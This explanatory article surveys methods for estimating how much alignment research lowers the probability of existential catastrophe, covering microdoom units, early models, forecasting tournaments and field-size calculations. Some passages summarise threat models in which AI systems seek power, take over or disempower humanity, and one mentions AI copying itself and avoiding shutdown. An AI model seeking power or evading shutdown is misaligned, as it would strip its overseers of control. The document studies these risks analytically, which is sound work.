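# Estimating how much alignment research lowers the probability of catastrophe

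## What these estimates measure and how they are built

Alignment research is the study of how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their designers and operators intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes two main technical problems: giving a system the right objective, and preventing harmful side effects when the objective is imperfect.

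Some researchers, donors and people choosing a career think advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They want to know how much alignment research lowers the probability of that outcome, and some of them estimate how much one more researcher, or one more million dollars, would reduce it. Some studies count only extinction, so two people with identical beliefs about AI can report different risks depending on the definition they use.

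### Units

Two units make these small probabilities easier to read. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, and a microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe.

| Probability | Basis points | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Estimates for large budgets are often given in basis points per $1 billion, and estimates for single projects in microdooms per $1 million. A basis point is 100 microdooms, so one basis point per $1 billion is 100 microdooms per $1 billion, or 0.1 microdooms per $1 million. Converting this to a figure per researcher-year requires a cost per researcher. At an illustrative $200,000 a year, $1 million pays for five researcher-years, so 0.1 microdooms per $1 million becomes 0.02 microdooms per researcher-year. If the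 catastrophe is extinction, one microdoom is equivalent to about 8,000 expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

A reduction in risk can be absolute or relative, and confusing the two can cause an error of a factor of ten or more. If the risk is 20%, an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points lowers it to 10%, while a relative reduction of 10% lowers it only to 18%. The absolute reduction equals the relative reduction multiplied by the starting risk, so a relative figure leaves out the starting risk, which is the most disputed number in the calculation.

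Average and marginal effects also differ. If 1,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, the average is 10 microdooms each. The next researcher may add far less, since the others have presumably taken the more tractable problems. Many models assume logarithmic returns, so every doubling of the field produces the same reduction in risk, and the marginal effect is inversely proportional to the field's size. Someone deciding whether to join the field needs the marginal estimate, while the average is useful for judging whether the field as a whole has been worth its cost.

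### The chain of assumptions

Research lowers the risk only if a series of things all happen. Every estimate assumes that series, including those whose authors never write it down. As a product it reads:

**ΔP = R × a × s × t × d × f × (1 − c)**

Here ΔP is the fall in the probability of existential catastrophe, and the factors are:

- *R*, the starting risk: the probability of catastrophe if nobody does the research in question;
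- *a*, the addressable share: the part of that risk which technical alignment research could remove at all, as opposed to risk from, say, deliberate misuse;
- *s*, the probability that the research succeeds;
- *t*, the probability that the result arrives before the systems it is for;
- *d*, the probability that the developers who matter adopt it;
- *f*, the fraction of the addressable risk that disappears once they do;
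- *c*, the share of the whole effect that would have come about anyway, because somebody else would have filled the post or found the result in time.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. For instance, the adoption probability is the chance that developers use a method given that it works and is ready, which may be much higher than the chance that they use whatever is available. For a marginal estimate, *s* is the increase in the chance of success from one more person or dollar, and *R* is the risk that remains after everyone else's work. The fraction *f* is negative if the research increases the risk.

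The factors are uncertain, and most of them depend on when advanced AI arrives, so they are correlated. Multiplying their separate averages can therefore give an answer far from the average of their product. This problem arose in one of the earliest models.

### Four ways of filling it in

The quickest method is to assume that the field as a whole removes some amount of risk, then divide that amount across its workers or its budget, with an allowance for diminishing returns. The assumed total is a single guess that covers everything from *a* to *f*.

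Multiplying probabilities along the chain takes more guesses, each about something narrower. *Power seeking AI and existential risk* describes how Joseph Carlsmith estimated the starting risk this way, assigning a probability to each of several steps toward catastrophe and multiplying them. Critics can dispute one step at a time, but small errors in the same direction compound.

A third approach is to ask forecasters for their probability of catastrophe, and then for the probability they would give if a particular research milestone had been reached. The difference between the two answers reflects adoption, timing and effect together, so no one has to model them, but it does not indicate how likely the research is to reach the milestone.

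Economists use optimisation models. They assume a curve that links spending to risk, put a value on survival, and solve for the level of spending at which the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. They therefore assume how effective research is in order to calculate how much to spend on it.

### The early models

The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, proposed a model of what extra resources for AI safety achieve, accounting for diminishing returns and uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2015 it put a much simpler tool on its website. The post that announced the tool, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, credits the method to Owen Cotton-Barratt and justifies it on the grounds that people find it very hard to guess the chance that their own career will avert a catastrophe, but somewhat easier to guess the quantities that determine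 that chance.

A user of the tool supplied four:

- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, bearing in mind all the safety work that people will do;
- the size of the safety research community by the time risky systems exist;
- how far one person's joining now changes that eventual size;
- the percentage of the bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert.

The first of these is the risk left over after other people's efforts, which is the right starting point for one additional person and the wrong one for judging the field as a whole. The last is a guess at most of the chain at once. A commenter on a later version of *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, in which users entered probability distributions instead of single numbers, wrote out the central formula as

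effect per researcher = (total risk × share averted by doubling) ÷ (2 × size of community)

This is half the simple average over the doubling. With invented inputs of 10% risk, 10% of that risk averted and 1,000 researchers, the estimated reduction in risk is 5 in a million, or 5 microdooms, for each researcher added to the eventual community.

The same commenter pointed out that the distribution version wrongly treated the eventual size of the community and the number of people one recruit adds to it as independent, although both depend on how long the field has to grow. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two futures are equally likely. In one, AI comes soon, the community reaches 1,000 and a recruit adds one person. In the other, AI comes late, the community reaches 10,000 and an early recruit adds ten. The recruit enlarges the field by 0.1% in both. But if the software draws the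 two quantities separately, it will sometimes pair the ten extra people with the community of 1,000, which raises the average to about 0.3%. If the two futures differ a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the average is about 25 times too high. The reply on behalf of the tool accepted the point and suggested either asking only by what fraction one person enlarges the field or building time into the model explicitly.

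Other readers objected that early work counts for more per person than late work, and that some problems take years of sequential work that adding people cannot speed up. The tool's makers agreed that they had left these factors out, and guessed that accounting for the value of early work would change the answer by less than a factor of ten. They expected the tool to be right to within a few orders of magnitude, so one user's estimate of 5 microdooms could be 500 or 0.05.

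The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group of volunteers, mostly students, spent January to May 2017 deciding where to donate £10,000. It built quantitative models of four organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. The central input of *A model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute* was the probability that MIRI would solve its research agenda. The group drew this probability from a Beta(10, 45) distribution. Beta distributions are a standard way to express uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1, and this one has a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The group based it on a rate of progress of 1% a year, which it admitted was "pretty made up".

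One critic thought the agenda was harder than almost any of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, saw no reason to expect a small team outside academia to solve it, and proposed a probability of one in a million instead. A defender replied that researchers solve the problems they set themselves far more often than that. The group's estimate was 180,000 times the critic's, and its distribution was so narrow that it gave almost no weight to values near one in a million. The spread in the model's output therefore didn't show how much the result depended on this choice. Another reader doubted that Google, Microsoft or the Chinese government would use MIRI's framework instead of their own, which is an objection to *d* rather than *s*. The reply was that MIRI might also succeed by passing on insights to such developers.

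The group then converted probabilities into the value of future lives, where disagreement was even larger. One reader estimated that the group's upper bound for the future population was about ten orders of magnitude below the philosopher Nick Bostrom's most conservative figure. People who differ that much about the future can still compare estimates of how much a project lowers the risk, which is the main advantage of stopping at microdooms.

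MIRI did not get the money, and a commenter on *Four quantitative models aggregation and final decision* understood this to be because the group started with a strong prior that no organisation does that much good, and the estimate for MIRI was too uncertain to shift it. In the simplest version of this adjustment, with a prior mean *m* and variance *v*, and a new estimate *x* with variance *w*, the revised estimate is (*xv* + *mw*) ÷ (*v* + *w*). As *w* grows, the revised estimate moves back towards *m*, however large *x* is. Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, had recommended the same procedure a year earlier, because naive estimates do not account for how robust the evidence is. The commenter was uneasy about the result because learning that extinction is possible and preventable ought to change one's view of how much good an organisation can do, but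 a sufficiently sceptical prior leaves that view almost unchanged.

The £10,000 went to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Sittler and Jacob L, in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, acknowledged that the exercise was weak evidence. Four of the nine members dropped out, the two leaders picked the shortlist partly on hunches, and the models were "extremely speculative" and built in the final weeks. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) nevertheless based the AI safety submodel in their journal article, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, on the MIRI model.

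In 2023 a set of simple models estimated, in microdooms, the effect of one more safety professional. By 2025 economists were asking what share of national income a society should spend on reducing the risk. Their literature has grown quickly. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites several other papers from the same autumn, on subjects such as development deadlines and verifying agreements to hold back.

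*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), published in April by a first-year university student, uses the full chain again in a calculator with deliberately sceptical defaults. The defaults are a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe, a 5% relative reduction for each doubling of cumulative research, a short career worth 1.7 researcher-years in a field with a total of 15,000, and a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.016% of a doubling. Multiplying these inputs gives a reduction in the probability of catastrophe of roughly 2 in 100 million. Hazem gives a catastrophe only an even chance of being permanent, which halves the result to about 0.01 microdooms.

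The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but one of the group's members pointed out in May that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Correcting this alone makes the result 33 times larger. Hazem now stands by the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

### The decisions behind the numbers

Hazem wanted to choose between doing safety research and earning money to give away, and the Global Priorities Project built its tool for people with much the same choice. Donors have to choose among causes, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, now runs a fund that uses explicit models to divide contributions among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Researchers already in the field have to decide which work to do. Cotton-Barratt hoped to steer them towards more effective projects, according to the Future of Life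 Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*. The Global Priorities Project's proposal shows how an estimate could help, since it favours direct safety work if human-level AI is near, but theory and building up the field if it is distant. Governments would use the economists' results to set budgets.

These people need something to compare a figure in microdooms with before they can act on it. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* offered a threshold of 1 in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future, so a career that does much worse than that is probably a poor use of one person's share. Hazem's sceptical inputs give a result about 100 times the threshold. This mostly shows that the threshold is low, since anyone free to choose a career for its effect on the world probably has more than an average share of influence.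 Hazem also found that matching the career's impact would take about $5 million a year in donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Dickens replied that for somebody who cares about the long-run future, the relevant comparison is with other ways of protecting it, for which the calculator had no figures.

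## Setting the starting risk and the share that research could remove

Every factor in the chain after *R* and *a* is at most 1, so a research programme can remove at most *R* × *a*, the addressable risk, even if it solves alignment completely, in time and for every developer. If someone puts the starting risk at 1%, their estimate for the whole field can be at most 10,000 microdooms, divided among everyone who works in it.

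### Surveys and tournaments

Nobody can observe *R*, so people who make these estimates base it on the judgement of others. One source is a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. Two more are the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and a follow-up adversarial collaboration in 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test forecasts, ran both.

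| Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median | Most that research could remove, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | 25% | 250,000 |
| Collaboration, concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 20% | 200,000 |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 30,000 |
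| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Collaboration, sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 0.12% | 1,200 |

The two halves of the collaboration answered the same question with medians of 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of about 170. With every other input unchanged, a project that lowers the risk by 1% in relative terms would avert 2,000 microdooms if the starting risk is 20% and 12 if it is 0.12%.

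The summit figure is the highest of the five, partly because of how the question was worded. It did not mention AI, and it counted permanent disempowerment, which some respondents did not regard as necessarily bad. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean up to 34.1%, well above the median. The sample also leans towards high numbers, as the organisers acknowledged, because people who expect AI to be harmless seldom work on preventing catastrophe. One commenter guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on the subject.

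The tournament had a broader membership of 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range political and economic questions, and 89 experts, about 30 of whom answered the AI questions as specialists. They worked in teams from June to October 2022, exchanging written arguments and revising their forecasts. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did best at this had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, and the best fifth of the AI experts, five people, had 0.24%. This may be because good judges see less risk, but superforecasters are also a small circle who often discuss forecasts with one another, which would help them predict each other whether or not they are right about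 AI.

The tournament's definition of extinction also leaves out any future in which billions of people survive under the permanent control of machines. On a second question, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and AI experts gave 12%. A civilisation could recover from such a disaster, so neither question measures existential catastrophe as defined here.

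The Forecasting Research Institute chose people for the collaboration because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The factor of 170 therefore measures the gap between two selected groups and is weak evidence of how opinion is spread among researchers in general.

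What makes it hard to dismiss is how little it shrank. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, the sceptical one rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants put their changes down to something other than the discussion. The groups also searched for events before 2030 that would bring them together. One of the best they found, whether independent evaluators discover that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, would be expected to close about 5% of the gap. (The institute's conditional trees study looks for informative events of this kind more systematically.)

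Much of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups' median probabilities for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, were 40% and 30%. A sceptic of this kind may accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that research done now would reduce the danger much.

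Somebody who finds both camps credible has to combine their estimates, and the result depends on the method. A weighted average gives an expected risk of about 10%, half the concerned camp's figure, if each camp is equally likely to be right, and 2.1% if the sceptics are 90% likely to be right. The geometric mean of the two estimates, which forecasters often use for pooling, is 1.5%. The weighted average is the natural choice for calculating an expected reduction in risk, and it depends mainly on how much credence the higher estimate gets.

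All these numbers are forecasts of what will happen, so they already account for the safety research the respondents expect. Several tournament teams listed the growth of AI safety among their reasons for a lower risk. The forecasts therefore work for estimating the effect of additional research, but they are too low for judging the field as a whole. Someone who forecasts a 20% risk and thinks research will have halved it puts the risk without that research at 40%.

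### How the tournament forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In the clearest case, AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

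The experts' advantage on the four questions is closer to one question's worth of evidence, about 2.5 to 1 in their favour, because all four track the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying the advantage over the four questions, as if they were independent, would overstate it at about 65 to 1. On climate technology, the experts' greater optimism made them less accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants in both failed to beat a rule that simply extended the current trend.

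The AI results bear on one part of the risk, the speed of progress. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much that speed matters. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, rising to 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. By the group's own answers, a superforecaster who becomes convinced that AGI will arrive by 2070 should therefore raise the estimate more than fourfold, but would still be at a sixth of the experts' figure. For extinction by 2200, the medians conditional on AGI by 2070 were 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts.

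The remaining gap concerns what AGI would do once it existed, and none of the 38 questions tests that. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-run risks. The scores therefore give no good reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, though they are a reason to adjust the superforecasters' unconditional figure for faster progress before using it. Another set of questions resolves in 2030.

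### The part that alignment research can reach

Some of the risk in these forecasts comes from AI that does what its operators want. A government could use obedient systems to make its rule permanent, or a terrorist could use one to design a pathogen. Better alignment might even make such tools more dependable. The addressable share *a* has to exclude this risk.

Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible scenarios. Seventy-five replied, in August 2020. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned systems: a single AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many AIs that learn to seek influence and eventually take it, and AIs that pursue easily measured targets until people lose some of their control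 over the future. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%. War, deliberate misuse and an open category of other scenarios made up the rest. Respondents had low confidence in their answers (a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6), and for every scenario at least one of them put the probability at 70% or higher.

A different method gave nearly the same split. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, started from public forecasts on the website Metaculus, which implied a 17% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100, or 26% if AGI arrives by 2070. The essay divided that 26% among scenarios according to competition, the speed of progress, the number of leading systems and whether they are aligned, then guessed how likely humanity would be to recover in each. The resulting existential risk was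 11.7%. Loss of control over AI contributed 5.7 percentage points of this, about half, though it accounted for only 35% of all the catastrophes. The other 6.0 points came mainly from wars and pandemics that AI had made worse. The agreement with the survey is weaker support than it looks, because the inputs were single best guesses and the essay took its scenarios partly from a classification that Clarke had co-written.

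In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked almost directly about the risk that research could remove. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic groups, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He also asked how likely the same outcome is because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer to that question was 30% and the mean about 40%.

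The answer to Bensinger's first question estimates the whole product *R* × *a*, so multiplying it by an addressable share would count that share twice. It is a very generous ceiling, however, because Bensinger told respondents to compare the real future with one in which ten thousand top researchers had worked on safety for 200 years before AGI. The gap between the answers to his two questions reflects risk that research alone would not remove. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, reasoning that technical research is necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 10% and 12%, and noted that the people who build AGI might not follow the research's recommendations.

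Wording and sample affect these answers as much as they affect the total. The 2020 survey also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route, and the median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. These answers were lower than those to Bensinger's question, even though the 2020 question covered more ways to fail and was put to a similar pool of people less than a year earlier.

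A rough *a* of one half therefore has some support, and moving it to 0.3 or 0.8 changes a result far less than the choice of *R* does. But *a* and *R* may be linked. In the collaboration, the developments that would most change the concerned group's minds tended to involve alignment, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in demonstrations of AI seeking power. If the small risk sceptics see comes largely from people with new weapons, their addressable share is smaller too. The summit attendees of 2026 also leaned away from alignment. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort on people using AI to seize power, and the group on average wanted slightly less on misaligned AI taking over. But the question was about where extra effort should go, so they may have thought the first problem more neglected.

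The estimate needs a further deduction when the risks are large. If misalignment would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, and other routes would do so independently with probability *q*, the total risk is *p* + *q* − *pq*. Eliminating misalignment leaves *q*, a fall of *p*(1 − *q*). If both are 10%, solving alignment would lower the total from 19% to 10%, nearly the full 10 points. If both are 50%, it would lower the total from 75% to 50%, only half of the full 50 points, because in half of the cases where misalignment would have caused a catastrophe, another route would still cause one.

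### Building the risk from premises

One way to estimate the starting risk is to break it into the events that a catastrophe would require. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this with six premises about the period to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how power over people and resources would help them carry those plans out.

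| Premise, supposing that those above it are true | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
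| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives a similar figure, 9.9%.

Alignment research mainly targets the third premise in the list, and halving that probability to 20% would remove about 2.6 percentage points from the total. Methods for detecting and correcting misbehaviour would act on the fourth and fifth. Carlsmith did not evaluate any interventions, so these examples only illustrate how to use the model. The model covers only misaligned systems seeking power, so most of its total is already risk that research could address. Applying the one-half from the surveys to it would therefore make the same deduction twice.

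Critics object that long chains of premises understate risk. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each extra step pulls the product down. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, while ten at 97% multiply to 74%. Forecasters also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have failed repeatedly, and a forecaster who doesn't account for that will set the next probability too low. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

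Carlsmith accepted the last point, called the product a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Carlsmith replied to the others that a short argument can hide conditions that must all hold, which biases the answer upwards. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, and also in terms of things going well, and got about 5% each time. This is weak evidence, because the same person chose all the numbers and tried to keep them consistent. Low and high values for the six premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, a wider range than the dispute over the number of steps seems likely to explain. Estimates from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report varied far more. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, they differed by about six orders of magnitude, even though the reviewers used the same framework and could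 see from the premises where they disagreed.

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to replace the single chain with a network. Its team mapped the main hypotheses about advanced AI as nodes, with arrows wherever the answer to one question should change the probability of another. For example, whether advanced systems will act as agents affects how likely they are to improve themselves, which affects how suddenly their abilities might grow. Once users enter probabilities, the software updates every node that depends on a changed one, so users don't have to track the correlations themselves. The network also includes several bad outcomes, such as a takeover by one system and a gradual loss of control, and more than one way to avoid misalignment, since developers can align a system beforehand or keep the ability to correct it later. This addresses much of the objection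 to chains, but it requires people to estimate many more inputs.

The safety research part of the network was the least finished, partly because the team could not tell how many research programmes were supposed to reduce the risk. One programme proposed training capable systems under human supervisors assisted by other AI systems. The team modelled it as succeeding only if the research finished before advanced AI arrived, the resulting systems could compete with unaligned ones, and the training objective was right. The team did not know how to represent research that misses its goal but still produces useful insights, although most of what one additional researcher contributes is probably this kind of work.

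## Spreading a total risk reduction over people and money

An estimate that divides an assumed total risk reduction among the people in the field depends most on that total. How the total is divided also matters, and in an example from 2023 it changed the result by a factor of almost six.

### One more career

The example is a set of three simple models for people who put the existential risk from AI above 20%. The main model has three inputs: a current workforce of 350, an "ideal" workforce of 100,000, and an absolute reduction in risk of 20 percentage points if the field reaches that size. It assumes logarithmic returns, as one would expect if nobody knows the difficulty of the problem to within several orders of magnitude. In this model, one additional career averts 49 microdooms.

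A curve that fits these inputs is

**reduction with N people = 0.2 × ln(N) ÷ ln(100,000)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 350 people to 351 raises ln(N) by 0.00285. Multiplying this by 0.2 and dividing by ln(100,000), which is about 11.5, gives just under 50 microdooms. Putting N + 1 in place of N, so that an empty field achieves nothing, gives 49.4. If the 20 points were instead the gain still available between 350 people and 100,000, the answer would be about 101. The published figure therefore seems to count the 20 points from the very beginning of the field.

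Such a curve implies, oddly, that the 350 people working in 2023 had already lowered the risk by 10.2 points, more than half of what 100,000 could achieve. Every doubling is worth 1.2 points, so the second person ever to join contributed as much as the last 50,000 would. The curve is more believable near the field's actual size, and the marginal estimate uses only its slope there. But that slope still depends on the assumed total reduction of 20 points.

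Dividing the 10.2 points among the 350 people gives an average of 291 microdooms each, compared with 50 for the next person to join. On a curve of this form, the average effect for N people is always ln(N) times the marginal effect, which is 5.9 times for 350 people and 7.6 times for 2,000.

The estimate is much more sensitive to some inputs than to others. Halving the total reduction halves it, and increasing the current workforce tenfold, to 3,500, cuts it from 50 microdooms to 5. But raising the ideal workforce a hundredfold, to 10 million, only lowers it from 50 to 35. Another of the 2023 models replaces the logarithmic curve with a straight line and assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, or about 10 microdooms per person. Under the logarithmic model, the same growth lowers the risk by only 5.8 points, but the earliest recruits contribute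 much more than later ones, so the estimate for the next person is higher.

Someone who puts the starting risk below 20% cannot use a 20-point total reduction. Suppose instead that a field of ideal size would remove half of the starting risk. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median risk of 3%, so the total reduction would be 1.5 points, and the next person in a field of 350 would avert 3.7 microdooms. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, the next person would avert 0.5 microdooms.

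### The size of the field

A workforce of 350 was a reasonable figure for 2023. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated about 400 in January of that year, up from an earlier figure of 300. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that by September 2025 there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. These estimates rest on an intuitive guess for each organisation in the field, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output.

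One commenter noticed that the new dataset also raised the figures for earlier years. They argued that if people usually work in the field for years before anyone lists them, the current count should probably be 50–100% higher too, at 1,650 to 2,200. The author replied that part of the revision came from assuming that every organisation had always had its present staff, which inflates past figures but not current ones. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post from April 2026, still uses a figure within the commenter's range, around 2,000 people, which its author had heard in several separate conversations.

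| Whom the count covers | People | Effect of one more person on the logarithmic curve, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce in the 2023 model | 350 | 50 |
| People working directly on existential risk from AI, January 2023 | 400 | 43 |
| Technical staff, September 2025 | 600 | 29 |
| Technical and non-technical staff, September 2025 | 1,100 | 16 |
| Everyone working on AI safety, April 2026 | 2,000 | 8.7 |
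| Ten times the 2023 workforce | 3,500 | 5.0 |

Updating only the headcount therefore reduces the 2023 estimate by more than four-fifths. That estimate was probably too high for a whole career even in 2023, because anyone who joined then has spent part of their career in a much larger field. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate the effect of adding one more person falls by about 17% a year.

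People also disagree about whom to count. *PSA*, a post from June 2026, argued that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and that most of the safety community does less direct work such as capability evaluations, risk assessment and policy. A commenter put the number doing direct alignment research at a few hundred, arguing that incremental work on today's models should count too. With 300 people, the curve gives 58 microdooms for the next person. But the 20-point reduction was assumed to come from the whole field, so anyone who counts fewer people has to lower the total to match.

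Counting only people at safety organisations also leaves out some researchers. Of 954 AI safety papers from two leading machine learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. If the people who wrote the other papers contribute to the assumed total risk reduction, the workforce count should include them.

### Unequal researchers

The remaining model from 2023 leaves out diminishing returns and represents how unevenly impact is spread. It assumes that the 350 people have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points and that 10% of them account for 90% of the effect. Those 35 people would therefore avert an average of about 2,570 microdooms each. The mean across all 350 is 286, but the median person averts 31 and the person at the 90th percentile 269, so more than nine out of ten are below the mean.

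These figures are averages that divide up an existing total. They don't measure how much a 351st person would add, or how much would have been lost if one of the 350 had chosen another career. If a leading researcher found something that a colleague would have found a year later, the leading researcher's marginal effect may be a small part of their share.

A marginal estimate can still be adjusted for the skew in impact. The median person has about 11% of the mean impact, so applying that share to the estimate of 8.7 microdooms for a field of 2,000 means a median recruit would avert about 0.94. The conclusion from the 2023 models was that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. With the 2026 headcount, a median recruit falls just short of that, even if the 20-point total is right.

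The 90% figure is an assumption. Hazem used data from Norwegian universities, where the most productive 20% of tenured staff produced half of the output and the less productive half produced 15%, so a person in the lower half produced 30% of the mean on average. This skew is much milder, but it measures how much people publish, and the influence of research is probably more concentrated than its quantity. Hazem counts a new graduate as 0.3 of an average researcher for two years and 0.7 for the next two, so 3.6 years of work count as 1.7 researcher-years.

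None of the 2023 models deducts anything for *c*, the share of the effect that would have happened anyway. This omission probably matters more now. Research fellowships were on course to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so a successful applicant may displace somebody nearly as good. Hazem argued against full replaceability using figures from MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year and the supply of working researchers only 1.25-fold. But a shortage of jobs would produce the same gap, and in that case anyone who turned down a job would almost certainly be replaced. The value of *c* probably depends on seniority. Organisations struggle to find experienced researchers who can supervise others, so adding one may make several junior researchers more productive, whereas an additional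 junior researcher takes up supervision that somebody else could have used.

### A low case and a central case

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses the same method, but with a plain average instead of a curve. Its author spent a couple of hours on it. He or she planned three estimates but dropped the high one, in which people live until the heat death of the universe, because the numbers were too large to compute. The other two convert into microdooms as follows.

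| | Low case | Central case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the field makes a difference | 1% | 50% |
| Reduction in risk if it does | 1% | 5% |
| Expected reduction, in microdooms | 100 | 25,000 |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Microdooms per researcher | 0.01 | 10 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Microdooms per researcher-year | 0.0005 | 2 |

The post then converts the results into years of human life. It assumes that extinction comes after 30 years in the low case and after 10 in the central case, which leaves about 83 billion and 500 billion years of life to save, respectively. A year of research then saves about 40 years of life in the low case and a million in the central case. The post equates this to saving one life per year of work in the low case and one every five minutes in the central case.

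The two answers differ by a factor of about 24,000. Different guesses about what the field achieves account for a factor of 250, the number of researchers and the number of years for a factor of 4 each, and the value placed on survival for the remaining factor of 6. The guesses about the field therefore contribute more than the other differences combined, and the post offers no evidence for either guess.

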